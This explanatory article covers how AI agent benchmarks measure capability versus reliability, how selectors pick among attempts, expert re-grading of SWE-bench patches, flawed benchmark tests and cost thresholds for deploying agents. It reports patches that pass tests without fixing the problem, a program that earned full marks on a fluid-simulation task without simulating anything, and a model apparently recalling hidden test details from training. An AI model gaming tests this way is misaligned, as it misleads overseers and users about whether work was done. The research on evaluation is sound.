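The training method makes this outcome more likely. The model attempts each task eight times, and the algorithm reinforces what it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the task, which happens 92% of the time when the success rate is 1%. Li and colleagues also left out tasks that the untrained model seemed to solve less than 8% of the time, so the hardest tasks played almost no part in the training.

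Reinforcement learning can lower pass@k when k is large. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems with many attempts. Yue and colleagues interpret this as training making the models more likely to find solutions they could already find, while narrowing the range of solutions they tried.

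Results could differ on long tasks with many tool calls. If a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts, and a set of 20 attempts has only a 2% chance of including a success. If training on shorter tasks raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the agent completes the long task 35% of the time, and 20 attempts are almost certain to include a success. A benchmark with 20 attempts per task would record this as a new capability, although the agent could already do every step. Whether training has added a capability or only made an old one more reliable therefore depends on the length of the task and on how many attempts the evaluator made before training.

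## Experiments on choosing the right attempt without an answer key

Training is one way to turn occasional success into regular success. Another is to let the agent make several attempts and have a selector choose which one to submit.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) showed that producing a correct answer is much easier than choosing it. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software-repair tasks, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250, counting a task as solved if any attempt passed the hidden tests. On competition math problems, they also tried selection methods that work without an answer key, including majority voting and reward models. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share of problems that Llama 3 8B solved at least once from 83% to 98%, but the share answered correctly using the best selection method rose only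 from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Voting levels off because extra samples only make the most common answer more certain to win. If a model gives the right answer in 10% of its samples and one particular wrong answer in 30%, an oracle will almost certainly find a correct sample among 100, but the vote will go to the wrong answer.

In *CodeMonkeys*, Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025) measured the same gap for a coding agent that made several attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, writing both tests and patches. At least one patch was correct for 69.8% of tasks. A selector chose which patch to submit, using the agent's tests and then a model that compared the best candidates. It chose a correct patch for 57.4% of tasks, so it missed an available correct patch for 12.4%.

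### When a wrong answer has a cost

These scores treat a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. Stroebl and colleagues dropped that assumption in an experiment on HumanEval. They drew 200 programs per problem from each model and accepted the first one that passed HumanEval's original tests. They then used the much fuller HumanEval+ tests to check whether the accepted program was correct. A correct program earned one point, and a wrong one lost zero, one, two, four or eight points, depending on the setting. If no program passed the original tests, the score was zero.

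They reshuffled the programs 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for every limit up to 200 attempts. The best limit was often below ten, and for some models and penalties it was zero, even though the calculation treated computing as free.

These limits are low because an accepted program is worth having only if its chance of being correct is above c/(c + 1), where c is the penalty in points for a wrong program. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, 67% for two, 80% for four and 89% for eight. In the earlier example with Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy fell from 84% on the first attempt to 58% on the second, the best limit was two attempts for a penalty of one point, one attempt for two or four points, and none for eight. More attempts always help only when wrong programs carry no penalty.

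The wrong programs that passed the original tests were also harder to read. They followed instructions about naming, comments and length less closely than the correct programs did.

### Fixes and harms

Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people, but in practice a model may have to write the tests itself or judge the programs by reading them. Hu compared these options on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote five programs per problem in each of three rounds, which gave 2,888 sets of five. The first program in each set served as the single attempt and was correct 72.3% of the time. At least one program was correct in 84.1% of the sets.

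| Selector | Score | Wrong first programs fixed | Correct first programs lost | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests | 80.5% | 235 | 0 | 69% |
| Model from the same family | 75.8% | 199 | 98 | 30% |
| Tests written by the model | 75.0% | 80 | 2 | 23% |
| Smaller model from another family | 74.3% | 175 | 118 | 17% |
| Oracle | 84.1% | 339 | 0 | 100% |

The selector fixes a set when it replaces a wrong first program with a correct one, and harms a set when it does the reverse. The same-family model fixed 199 of the 2,888 sets and harmed 98, for a net gain of 101 sets, or 3.5 points.

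The same result follows from rates. Let R be the share of sets where the first program is wrong but another is correct, and C the share where the first is already correct. If the selector fixes a fraction q of the first group and harms a fraction h of the second, then:

gain = Rq − Ch

Here R is 11.7% and C is 72.3%, so there were about six times as many sets the same-family model could harm as sets it could fix. It fixed 58.7% of the sets it could fix and harmed only 4.7% of those it could harm, but because there were so many more of the latter, the harm cancelled half of the gain.

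Harm matters even more for a reliable agent. Suppose the first attempt is correct 95% of the time and an oracle would reach 98%. A selector that fixed every fixable case would still lose its whole gain if it replaced 3.2% of the correct first attempts with wrong ones.

Tests written by the model did little harm because they seldom changed which program was selected. The model produced usable tests for 77% of the sets, and some program passed them in only 36%. In most of the other sets, the selector kept the first program. Hu had predicted that generated tests would beat a model's reading of the code, but the difference between the generated tests and the same-family model was not statistically significant. The generated tests were clearly the safer choice for someone who needs to avoid breaking correct work.

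Most users would probably get less than the 69% for public tests, because those tests were written for each problem by someone who knew what the correct program should do. Hu calls them a partial oracle, and checked only 50 tasks for overlap with the official tests.

### When there is little to select

Hu also ran selectors on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, again in three rounds. The first answer was correct 47.6% of the time, and an oracle over five answers reached only 50.7%. In 88% of the sets, all five answers were the same. The same-family model replaced a wrong first answer with a correct one in five sets but did the reverse in 15, which lowered the score to 46.0%. Majority voting also scored 46.0%.

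On hard problems from the MATH dataset, the best method was to group mathematically equal answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and choose from the strongest group. It scored 4.7 points higher than voting on the answers as written. Letting the same-family model choose scored 3.2 points lower than that vote, though this may not hold for other models.

Hu recommends that developers measure the oracle gap on a small labelled set before adopting a selector. On GPQA-Diamond, such a test would have shown that even a perfect selector could add only three points. A different model or a higher temperature might give more varied answers and a larger gap, so the test has to use the setup the developer plans to run.

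### Why selection by generated tests fails

Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, divided failed selections into three kinds:

- In a generation failure, none of the attempts is correct.
- In a test-discrimination failure, a correct program and a wrong one get identical results on every generated test.
- In an aggregation failure, the test results do separate them, but the selector still picks the wrong one.

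Suppose a program should round half a cent up, and none of the generated tests includes half a cent. An otherwise correct program that rounds it down passes the same tests as a correct one, so no selector that uses only test results can tell them apart. Better rules for combining the results would help only with aggregation failures.

Galanti and colleagues measured each kind of loss by calculating the score of an imaginary selector that makes the best possible use of the test results but can't tell apart programs with identical results. The gap between the oracle's score and this score is the loss from test discrimination, and the gap between this score and the real selector's score is the loss from aggregation. Their real selector, CodeT, looks for groups of programs that agree with one another on the generated tests.

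With 500 attempts per task, aggregation failures lowered scores by 4.3 to 7.7 points, depending on the benchmark, and test-discrimination failures lowered them by 5.4 to 18.6 points. BigCodeBench, whose tasks require many calls to software libraries, was the clearest case of tests that fail to discriminate. On LiveCodeBench, 57% of tasks had no correct program among the 500, so a better selector could not help on those tasks.

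The same experiments allow a comparison of public and generated tests on four benchmarks. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with 50 attempts per task:

| Benchmark | Single attempt | Generated tests | Public tests | Oracle | Recovered by generated tests | Recovered by public tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 69.6% | 77.5% | 78.6% | 87.3% | 45% | 51% |
| HumanEval+ | 82.6% | 84.1% | 90.9% | 92.7% | 15% | 82% |
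| LiveCodeBench | 16.3% | 28.0% | 33.7% | 37.1% | 56% | 84% |
| BigCodeBench | 47.9% | 56.2% | 67.8% | 76.9% | 29% | 69% |

Public tests recovered more than generated tests on every benchmark, as they did in Hu's study, but the shares vary too much to generalize from any single figure. The LiveCodeBench comparison is less exact because the score for generated tests comes from a separate set of attempts. For BigCodeBench, Galanti and colleagues showed the selector some of the benchmark's own tests as "public" tests and kept the rest for grading, which few users could do.

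The experiments mainly tested whether a small model with several attempts can replace a large one. With eight attempts and public tests, the 7B model scored 89.4% on HumanEval+, compared with 85.1% for a single attempt by the 32B model from the same family. The 7B model also did better on BigCodeBench, and the two were nearly level on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench. These results are consistent with the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues described, because that ceiling rules out catching up for only some pairs of models.

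Part of the explanation is that the larger model was mainly more reliable. On BigCodeBench, the 3B model solved 41.3% of tasks with one attempt and the 32B model 56.6%, but with 50 attempts they solved 75.6% and 75.5% at least once. Compression also mainly affected reliability. Reducing the weights of Qwen3.6-27B from 16 bits to one lowered its single-attempt score by 2.2 to 8.3 points across the four benchmarks, but changed the share of tasks it solved at least once in 50 attempts by no more than 1.5 points. Two to four attempts with public tests recovered the lost accuracy.

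### Judging an agent's whole attempt

Each program in these two studies came from a single response. But an agent's attempt can run to dozens of commands, and the selector has to judge from the record whether they produced the right result.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to compare attempts in pairs. The model read the records of both attempts and rated each one on a 20-level scale. Each score was the average of all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, rather than the single rating it would have written. The model rated each pair on three questions: whether the attempt met every requirement, whether the output matched what the task required, and whether the logs were free of errors. It answered each question eight times, and a tournament of these comparisons determined which attempt to submit.

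One example shows why the finer score helps. An agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. In one attempt, it waited five minutes for the slow original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In another, it gave up waiting, copied the database, added indexes to the copy and ran the original query there. Both attempts reported a successful comparison, but only the first attempt's query was correct. A judge that wrote ratings from one to five gave both attempts the same rating in 88 of 100 trials and favoured the correct one in the other 12. The weighted average with 20 levels produced no ties. It favoured the correct attempt in 77 trials and the wrong one in 23, an error the coarse judge never made.

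On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time and the selected attempt 86.5%. An oracle that always picked a successful attempt when there was one would have reached 92.1%, so the selector achieved 38% of the possible improvement. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the gain was about three tasks out of a possible eight.

Kwok and colleagues also tested a weaker setup on the same benchmark, with 20 attempts per task. Having the judge compare every pair of attempts raised the score from 52.6% to 67.4%. This larger gain shows that the method can find many more successes when single attempts fail often, but without an oracle score for those attempts, there is no way to calculate what share of the possible gain it recovered.

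One experiment on SWE-bench Verified used a selector to choose among one attempt each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The models' average score was 76.1%, the selector reached 78.2%, and an oracle would have reached 84.4%, so the selector recovered 25% of the gap between the average and the oracle. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% by itself, so a developer who would otherwise use that model alone gains 1.4 points but has to run two more agents and a judge.

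The other two tests covered medicine and robotics. On MedAgentBench, where an agent looks up and enters information in a simulated patient-record system, selecting among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 raised the score from 70.2% to 73.3%. On RoboRewardBench, a judge watches two videos of a robot and decides which shows more progress on the task. The method was right for 87.4% of 500 pairs, compared with 70.8% when the same model wrote a single whole-number rating. The robotics result measures how well the judge compares attempts, not whether robots completed more tasks.

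The method produced smaller gains in *SWE-Verifier* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), which applied it to three attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified, with the agent's own model as the judge. MiniMax-M2.7 rose from 75.5% to 75.9%, about 6% of the gap to the oracle score of 82.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 72.6% to 74.3%, about 21% of the gap to its oracle score of 80.6%. Selection also made the work 3.5 times as expensive for MiniMax and 4.2 times as expensive for DeepSeek. The gains may have been smaller because a model that judges its own attempts may repeat its own mistakes, but the test also used different agents and a different mix of attempts, which may explain part of the difference.

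### One copy of the world for each attempt

Selecting among complete attempts works in these experiments because the rejected ones have no lasting effects. Candidate programs are just text. Agents on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench change files and run commands, but each attempt has its own copy of the machine, and the software deletes the copies used by rejected attempts.

If a hotel's agent succeeds 30% of the time and makes ten attempts on the hotel's one live booking system, about seven will go wrong. Some might charge the guest's card twice or email the wrong dates. A selector could still identify the best attempt, but the guest would already have the emails. Any refund would be a new transaction, which can take days and may not return every fee.

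To make k attempts and keep one, the hotel therefore needs k copies of everything the agent can change. It can copy its own database but not the bank or an outside booking site, and the guest would have to answer the same questions ten times.

One remedy is to have the agent make its attempts in a sandbox. Each attempt uses a copy of the database, and the email and payment tools only record what they would have done. A selector chooses one attempt, and software then carries out its actions once in the real system. The software has to check again that each change is still possible, because the real system may have changed in the meantime. For example, someone else may have booked the last free room. The sandbox also can't show that a bank would decline a card, because no payment is actually sent.

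The MedAgentBench result is the closest evidence for this approach, since the agent worked on simulated patient records and selection raised its score by 3.1 points. But Kwok and colleagues didn't carry out the chosen attempts in a real hospital system, so their experiment doesn't show how often a choice made in the sandbox would still work outside it.

### Checking before each action

Another remedy is to select among actions instead of complete attempts. An agent's proposed action is only text until the harness carries it out, so software can generate several proposals and carry out only the one a verifier ranks highest. This needs no copy of the database, and the guest sees a single conversation.

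Small improvements at each step can add up. If the hotel request requires nine correct actions and the agent gets each one right 87.5% of the time, it completes the request 30% of the time. If checking halves the error rate of each action, the success rate rises to 56%.

Kwok and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks with the same scoring method. On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark and the more relevant one for a hotel, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 48.7% of the time without selection, 54.0% when the verifier chose among three proposals at each step, and 55.7% with nine. On Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate rose from 49.8% to 51.4% with three proposals and to 54.3% with nine.

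Zou and colleagues found that most checks on an agent's individual steps were unnecessary. In a first test with MiniMax-M2.7 on SWE-bench Verified, the agent's own model chose among alternatives at every step, and the agent scored 76.0% at 2.3 times the normal cost. When the model did this only at steps where the agent was about to finish, about 4% of the total, the agent scored 76.6% at 1.3 times the normal cost.

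Zou and colleagues then trained a small four-billion-parameter model to determine when to check. The model predicts what the agent's proposed action would do and scores it. If the score is high, the harness carries out the action at once. If it is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model selects one. To build the training data, the researchers replayed many alternative actions from the same starting points and recorded what happened. This method therefore also needs resettable environments, but only before deployment.

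| SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.5% | 1.00× | 72.6% | 1.00× |
| Choice among three complete attempts | 75.9% | 3.50× | 74.3% | 4.19× |
| Agent's own model checks every step | 75.3% | 3.35× | 72.7% | 3.99× |
| Trained model checks selected steps | 77.2% | 1.09× | 74.3% | 1.13× |

With the trained model, the agents considered alternatives at fewer than 4% of their steps. For DeepSeek, this gave the same score as choosing among three complete attempts, at about a quarter of the cost. Zou and colleagues counted the small model's computing as free because it runs locally, so the real cost is somewhat higher.

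The gains are under two points, and MiniMax's scores varied by about a point between runs, so chance may account for part of its improvement. Zou and colleagues also chose the score threshold that triggers a check by testing MiniMax on 202 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. For DeepSeek they used a fixed threshold without tuning it, so the DeepSeek result is the cleaner test.

Both experiments measured only whether the agent finished the task, not how often a check prevents serious harm. Most mistakes in a software project can be undone. To protect guests, the hotel would need to know the check's false acceptance rate for payments and emails, which is how often it lets a wrong one through.

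The rule for choosing an action would also have to change. Zou and colleagues' system carries out the highest-scoring valid proposal even if all of them score badly. That is reasonable when the agent is only searching a file, since it can search again. For payments, the hotel should set a minimum score and pass the request to its staff if no proposal reaches that score.

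## Expert re-grading of work that passed the tests

The recovered shares in the previous section are based on the assumption that a patch is correct if it passes a benchmark's hidden tests. But a patch that passes may still miss the real problem, break something the tests don't cover, or be too untidy to maintain. Having experts grade the same work again is one way to find out how often this happens.

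### Would the maintainers merge it?

In March 2026, the research organisation METR compared SWE-bench Verified scores with the decisions of maintainers, who review proposed changes to an open-source project and merge the good ones into its code. It recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they would any proposed change, and either accepted it or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR didn't tell them whether a patch came from a person or a model. For the main comparison, they reviewed only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected.

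Maintainers can also turn down good work, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, although on average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable. To allow for this strictness, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were 24.2 percentage points below the test scores on average, and the unadjusted rates 34.9 points below. Together, the two gaps imply roughly these averages:

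| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Accepted, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patches | 58% | 23% | 33% |
| Human patches | 100% | 68% | 100% |

The maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the AI patches that passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. METR's summary is that the maintainers would not merge roughly half of them.

METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the adjustment because it leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline. That baseline comes from only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%. The gap would then be between 16 and 29 points, which is still large.

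Hiding the source of each patch matters because reviewers are harder on code when they know an AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how likely they were to accept, without requesting an explanation, a change that had passed all automated checks. When the change added tests, 79.5% said they were likely to accept it from a human and 61.5% from an AI. The difference was largest for rewrites that shouldn't alter what a program does. METR admits that its maintainers may have guessed the source of some patches from their style, or recognised human patches from the project's history.

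### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as wordy code or a disregard for the project's conventions, and others because they broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't work. With Claude Opus 4, many test failures gave way to patches whose only fault was poor quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models.

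METR also tried a lower bar, counting a patch as good if it passed the tests and the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of human patches reached 80%, but the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores, so fussiness over details doesn't explain the gap.

The gap also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, so a team can't assume the average applies to its own code.

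Stronger tests can catch some of these failures without a human reviewer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study that added tests to SWE-bench and found 345 patches that the original tests had wrongly passed. The corrections affected 24.4% of the entries on the human-screened version of the benchmark. But extra tests won't detect confusing code or a design the project's maintainers don't want.

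Maintainers also make the opposite mistake of accepting work that falls short. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged fixes by coding agents that were meant to make programs faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. A reviewer who reads the code but doesn't time it can easily miss such failures.

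### Trends and limits

METR found weaker evidence that the gap was growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the trend was in the opposite direction. METR therefore considers the size of the gap well established but the evidence for its growth only suggestive.

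It also converted the scores to time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the test results and eight minutes based on the maintainers' grades. These estimates are rough, because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks.

The agents had one attempt and couldn't revise their patches after feedback. Human contributors usually can, and many of the agents' faults look fixable that way, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work. The maintainers had to review the patches without continuous integration, the software that runs a project's tests and style checks on every proposed change. METR told them that the patches had passed tests and asked them to overlook the lack of new tests, which favoured the agents.

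The models are also old by now. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR's Joel Becker said that with capabilities doubling every three to six months, even tenfold gaps close quickly.

Nobody seems to have repeated the blinded review with 2026 models. The nearest test is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote down what they would require before merging a change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Programs and language models grade each patch against these criteria, and a patch that fails any essential one scores zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50, averaged over five runs.

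In one task, the agent had to send every warning through a new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was the same, but the code would go wrong if someone later changed where the function sends its text, so the patch failed. More attempts wouldn't help much with such a consistent error.

FrontierCode shows that 2026 models still miss maintainers' requirements on hard tasks. It doesn't show whether METR's gap has narrowed, because its tasks are harder than METR's, the announcement gives no separate score for passing the tests alone, and no maintainer reviewed the finished patches blind. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) also grades patches as a maintainer would, on 100 tasks written by experts. The highest and lowest scores among its seven frontier models were 35 points apart, and no task was solved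 by all seven. Its graders have not yet been independently audited.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

A test can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Of all 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests that required one particular implementation, 18.8% had tests for features the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other problems.

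One task asks the agent to add support for type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the task description, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another task, the description covers one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests check fixes for three.

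OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then examined SWE-bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. Agents investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. A separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

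| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks audited in depth | 138 | 286 |
| Judged flawed | about 82 | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the whole set | at least 16% | 27% or 34% |

The 59.4% is the share of flawed tasks among those OpenAI audited, not among all of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI picked tasks its model often failed, where overly strict tests are most likely. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, and the true share is higher if any of the 362 unaudited tasks are also flawed. Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%.

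OpenAI conducted both audits and sells models that these benchmarks rank, but independent work has found the same kind of fault. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, reran some of SWE-bench Pro's grading. With an option that cuts off internet access, the grader rejected none of 59 patches that had previously passed. But when they supplied only the software modules that the reference solution used, the grader rejected four models' working patches that relied on other modules.

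Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, logged every fault they found while building their own benchmark. Of the 28 faults, 24 caused correct work to fail and two let wrong work pass. They had initially blamed the model in all but one case.

These findings don't contradict METR's. METR mostly reviewed patches that had passed, so it could find tests that were too lenient, while OpenAI started from failures and mostly found tests that were too strict. METR did check 31 failing patches on 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work. But that sample wasn't random, and the check could reveal an overly strict test only if the patch was correct, since a wrong patch should fail anyway.

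A model can still pass some broken tasks. The best reported score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks is 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the top model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that miss incomplete fixes, and the engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. On others, the model may have guessed what the hidden tests required or remembered it from training.

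### When the engineering works but the research doesn't

Tests are even less useful when the task is to answer an open question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

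The agents did all the engineering themselves. They searched the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced code that reproduced every reported result. A program that checked only these steps would have passed their work. But the original authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

One question was how to detect that a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike what it was trained on. The agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and wrote a paper arguing that no such signal offers an advantage. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent had given up on all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never changed course afterwards.

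The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. Their own review model never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and its reviews included many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. When one outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave its verdict too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues note that the harsher AI reviews might serve as a verifier, but with only two papers, both bad, they couldn't tell whether those reviews would separate good papers from bad ones or reject everything.

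Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some team members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, failed in much the same ways.

The study provides more evidence about single attempts than about best-of-k capability. With 95% confidence, two failures in two graded attempts rule out only success rates above about 78%. The similar mistakes in every run are better evidence that trying again wouldn't have helped.

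Blind peer review would be a poor way to pick the best of many such papers. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

### What a flawed test does to best-of-k scores

If the tests are too lenient, more attempts can widen the gap between the score and what the user gets. In METR's adjusted averages, 58% of attempts pass the tests and 33% are also mergeable. If those rates applied equally to every task, at least one of five attempts would pass on 99% of tasks. But a patch picked at random from those that pass would be mergeable only 58% of the time, so the project would get a usable patch on 57% of tasks. The gap would grow from about 24 points to 41. If the agent instead always passed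 the same 58% of tasks, the gap would stay at 24.

If every attempt had the same chance of being mergeable on every task, the same five attempts would include a mergeable patch on 87% of tasks. But a maintainer would still have to pick it out from the other patches that pass the tests.

In an extreme case, an agent can pass the tests without doing the task. One of Liu and colleagues' tasks was to write software to simulate fluid flow. They found that a 134-line program could get full marks without simulating anything. It used formulas from the task description and reported an error of zero, which the grader did not check. A selector that relied on this grader would rate the program as highly as a real simulator.

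Overly strict tests lower both pass@1 and pass@k. If no reasonable solution can pass, both are zero for that task, and the agent appears unable to do it. If a correct solution can pass by luck, strict tests can also make a reliable agent look erratic. Suppose an agent fixes the type-hint problem correctly 80% of the time, but only one in ten of its correct fixes uses the name get_annotation. Its pass@1 is 8% and its pass@20 is 81%. This looks like a large gap between capability and reliability, although a user would get a working fix four times out of five.

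When tests require details that the task description leaves unclear, using them to select among attempts favours a lucky guess, or a memory of the original fix, over equally good work. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had added it.

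Repeated attempts can also help expose a bad test. Liu and colleagues recommend checking the answer key whenever several independently written solutions agree with each other but not with the key. In one case, three models produced identical currency figures that the grader marked wrong because the key used a scale factor that the task description never defined. Agreement doesn't prove the key wrong, since models can share a mistake.

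## Standards and cost calculations: how reliable different uses must be

The reliability threshold is how often the agent has to be right before the hotel's staff can stop checking its booking changes. It depends on what a correct change is worth and what a wrong one costs, so the hotel couldn't work it out from test results alone, even if the test scored every change correctly.

### The break-even threshold

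Suppose each success brings a benefit B, each failure costs C, and doing nothing costs nothing. An agent with a per-task success rate of p then gains pB − (1 − p)C per attempt on average. Acting without review pays only if this is positive, which requires:

p > C / (B + C)

The reliability an agent needs depends only on the ratio of C, the cost of a failure, to B, the benefit of a success. If a failure costs nine times what a success brings, the agent needs more than nine successes for every failure to produce a net benefit.

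| C/B | Threshold | A plausible use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Drafting text, where a bad draft wastes as much time as a good one saves |
| 9 | 90% | Changing a hotel booking that staff can put right by phone |
| 99 | 99% | Sending a customer a binding price quote |
| 999 | 99.9% | Paying a supplier by bank transfer |

These uses are examples, and each business would have to estimate its own ratios. Stroebl and colleagues' rule for accepting a program is the same formula with B set to one point.

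Best-of-k capability doesn't appear in the formula. The agent that gets 30% of booking changes right falls below even the 50% threshold, although it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A verifier can help. With the hotel's pass/fail check, the odds that an accepted change is correct are 27 to 7, so acting on accepted changes pays if a wrong one costs less than 3.9 times what a correct one brings in.

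The threshold also applies to each kind of request separately. So although agent A averages 60%, it could handle the six kinds it always gets right, whatever the ratio in the table.

### Ten failures a day

An agent with a 99.9% success rate that handles 10,000 tasks a day fails about ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. It would go a whole day without failing about once in 60 years. To average one failure per 30-day month, it would need a success rate of 99.9997%.

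The number of tasks doesn't change the break-even threshold if the costs simply add up. In 10,000 tasks at 99.9% reliability, ten failures that cost $999 each cancel out 9,990 successes worth $1 each.

But the total cost often isn't proportional to the number of failures. The hotel's staff may be able to fix five wrong bookings a day but fall behind at ten. Failures can also come in clusters. If the hotel rewrites its policy on booking changes and the agent misreads the new version, hundreds of bookings could go wrong in one afternoon, even if the average over the year is still ten a day.

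### Failures that differ in severity

A single success rate counts every failure the same, however much it costs. Suppose two agents both succeed 99% of the time. One agent's failures are all formatting errors that cost $10 to fix, so they cost an average of 10 cents per task. The other agent makes mostly the same errors, but once in 10,000 tasks it sends $100,000 to the wrong account. Its failures cost an average of about $10.10 per task, roughly a hundred times as much.

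Rabanser and colleagues point out that safety-critical industries assess the probability of a failure separately from its consequences. A part that rarely fails, but fails disastrously, may be less acceptable than one that often fails harmlessly.

The cost of a failure also depends on whether someone can undo it. If a correct booking change is worth $20 to the hotel and a wrong one costs $180, the break-even success rate is 90%. If staff can reverse each wrong change for $20, the break-even rate drops to 50%. But staff can only reverse the mistakes that someone notices. If they catch half in time, the average cost of a mistake is $100 and the break-even rate is about 83%.

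The average cost of failures is a poor guide to how reliable a system must be when a single failure could put a company out of business. A hotel can survive a thousand $180 mistakes more easily than the loss of all its reservation records. Engineers in established fields therefore set a separate limit on how often failures of each severity may occur.

### Safety integrity levels

Chemical plants, railways and many other industries use electronic systems to prevent accidents, such as a shutdown valve that closes when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The general standard for them is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), known as IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a limit on dangerous failures:

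| Level | Needed at most once a year: probability of failure per demand | Needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
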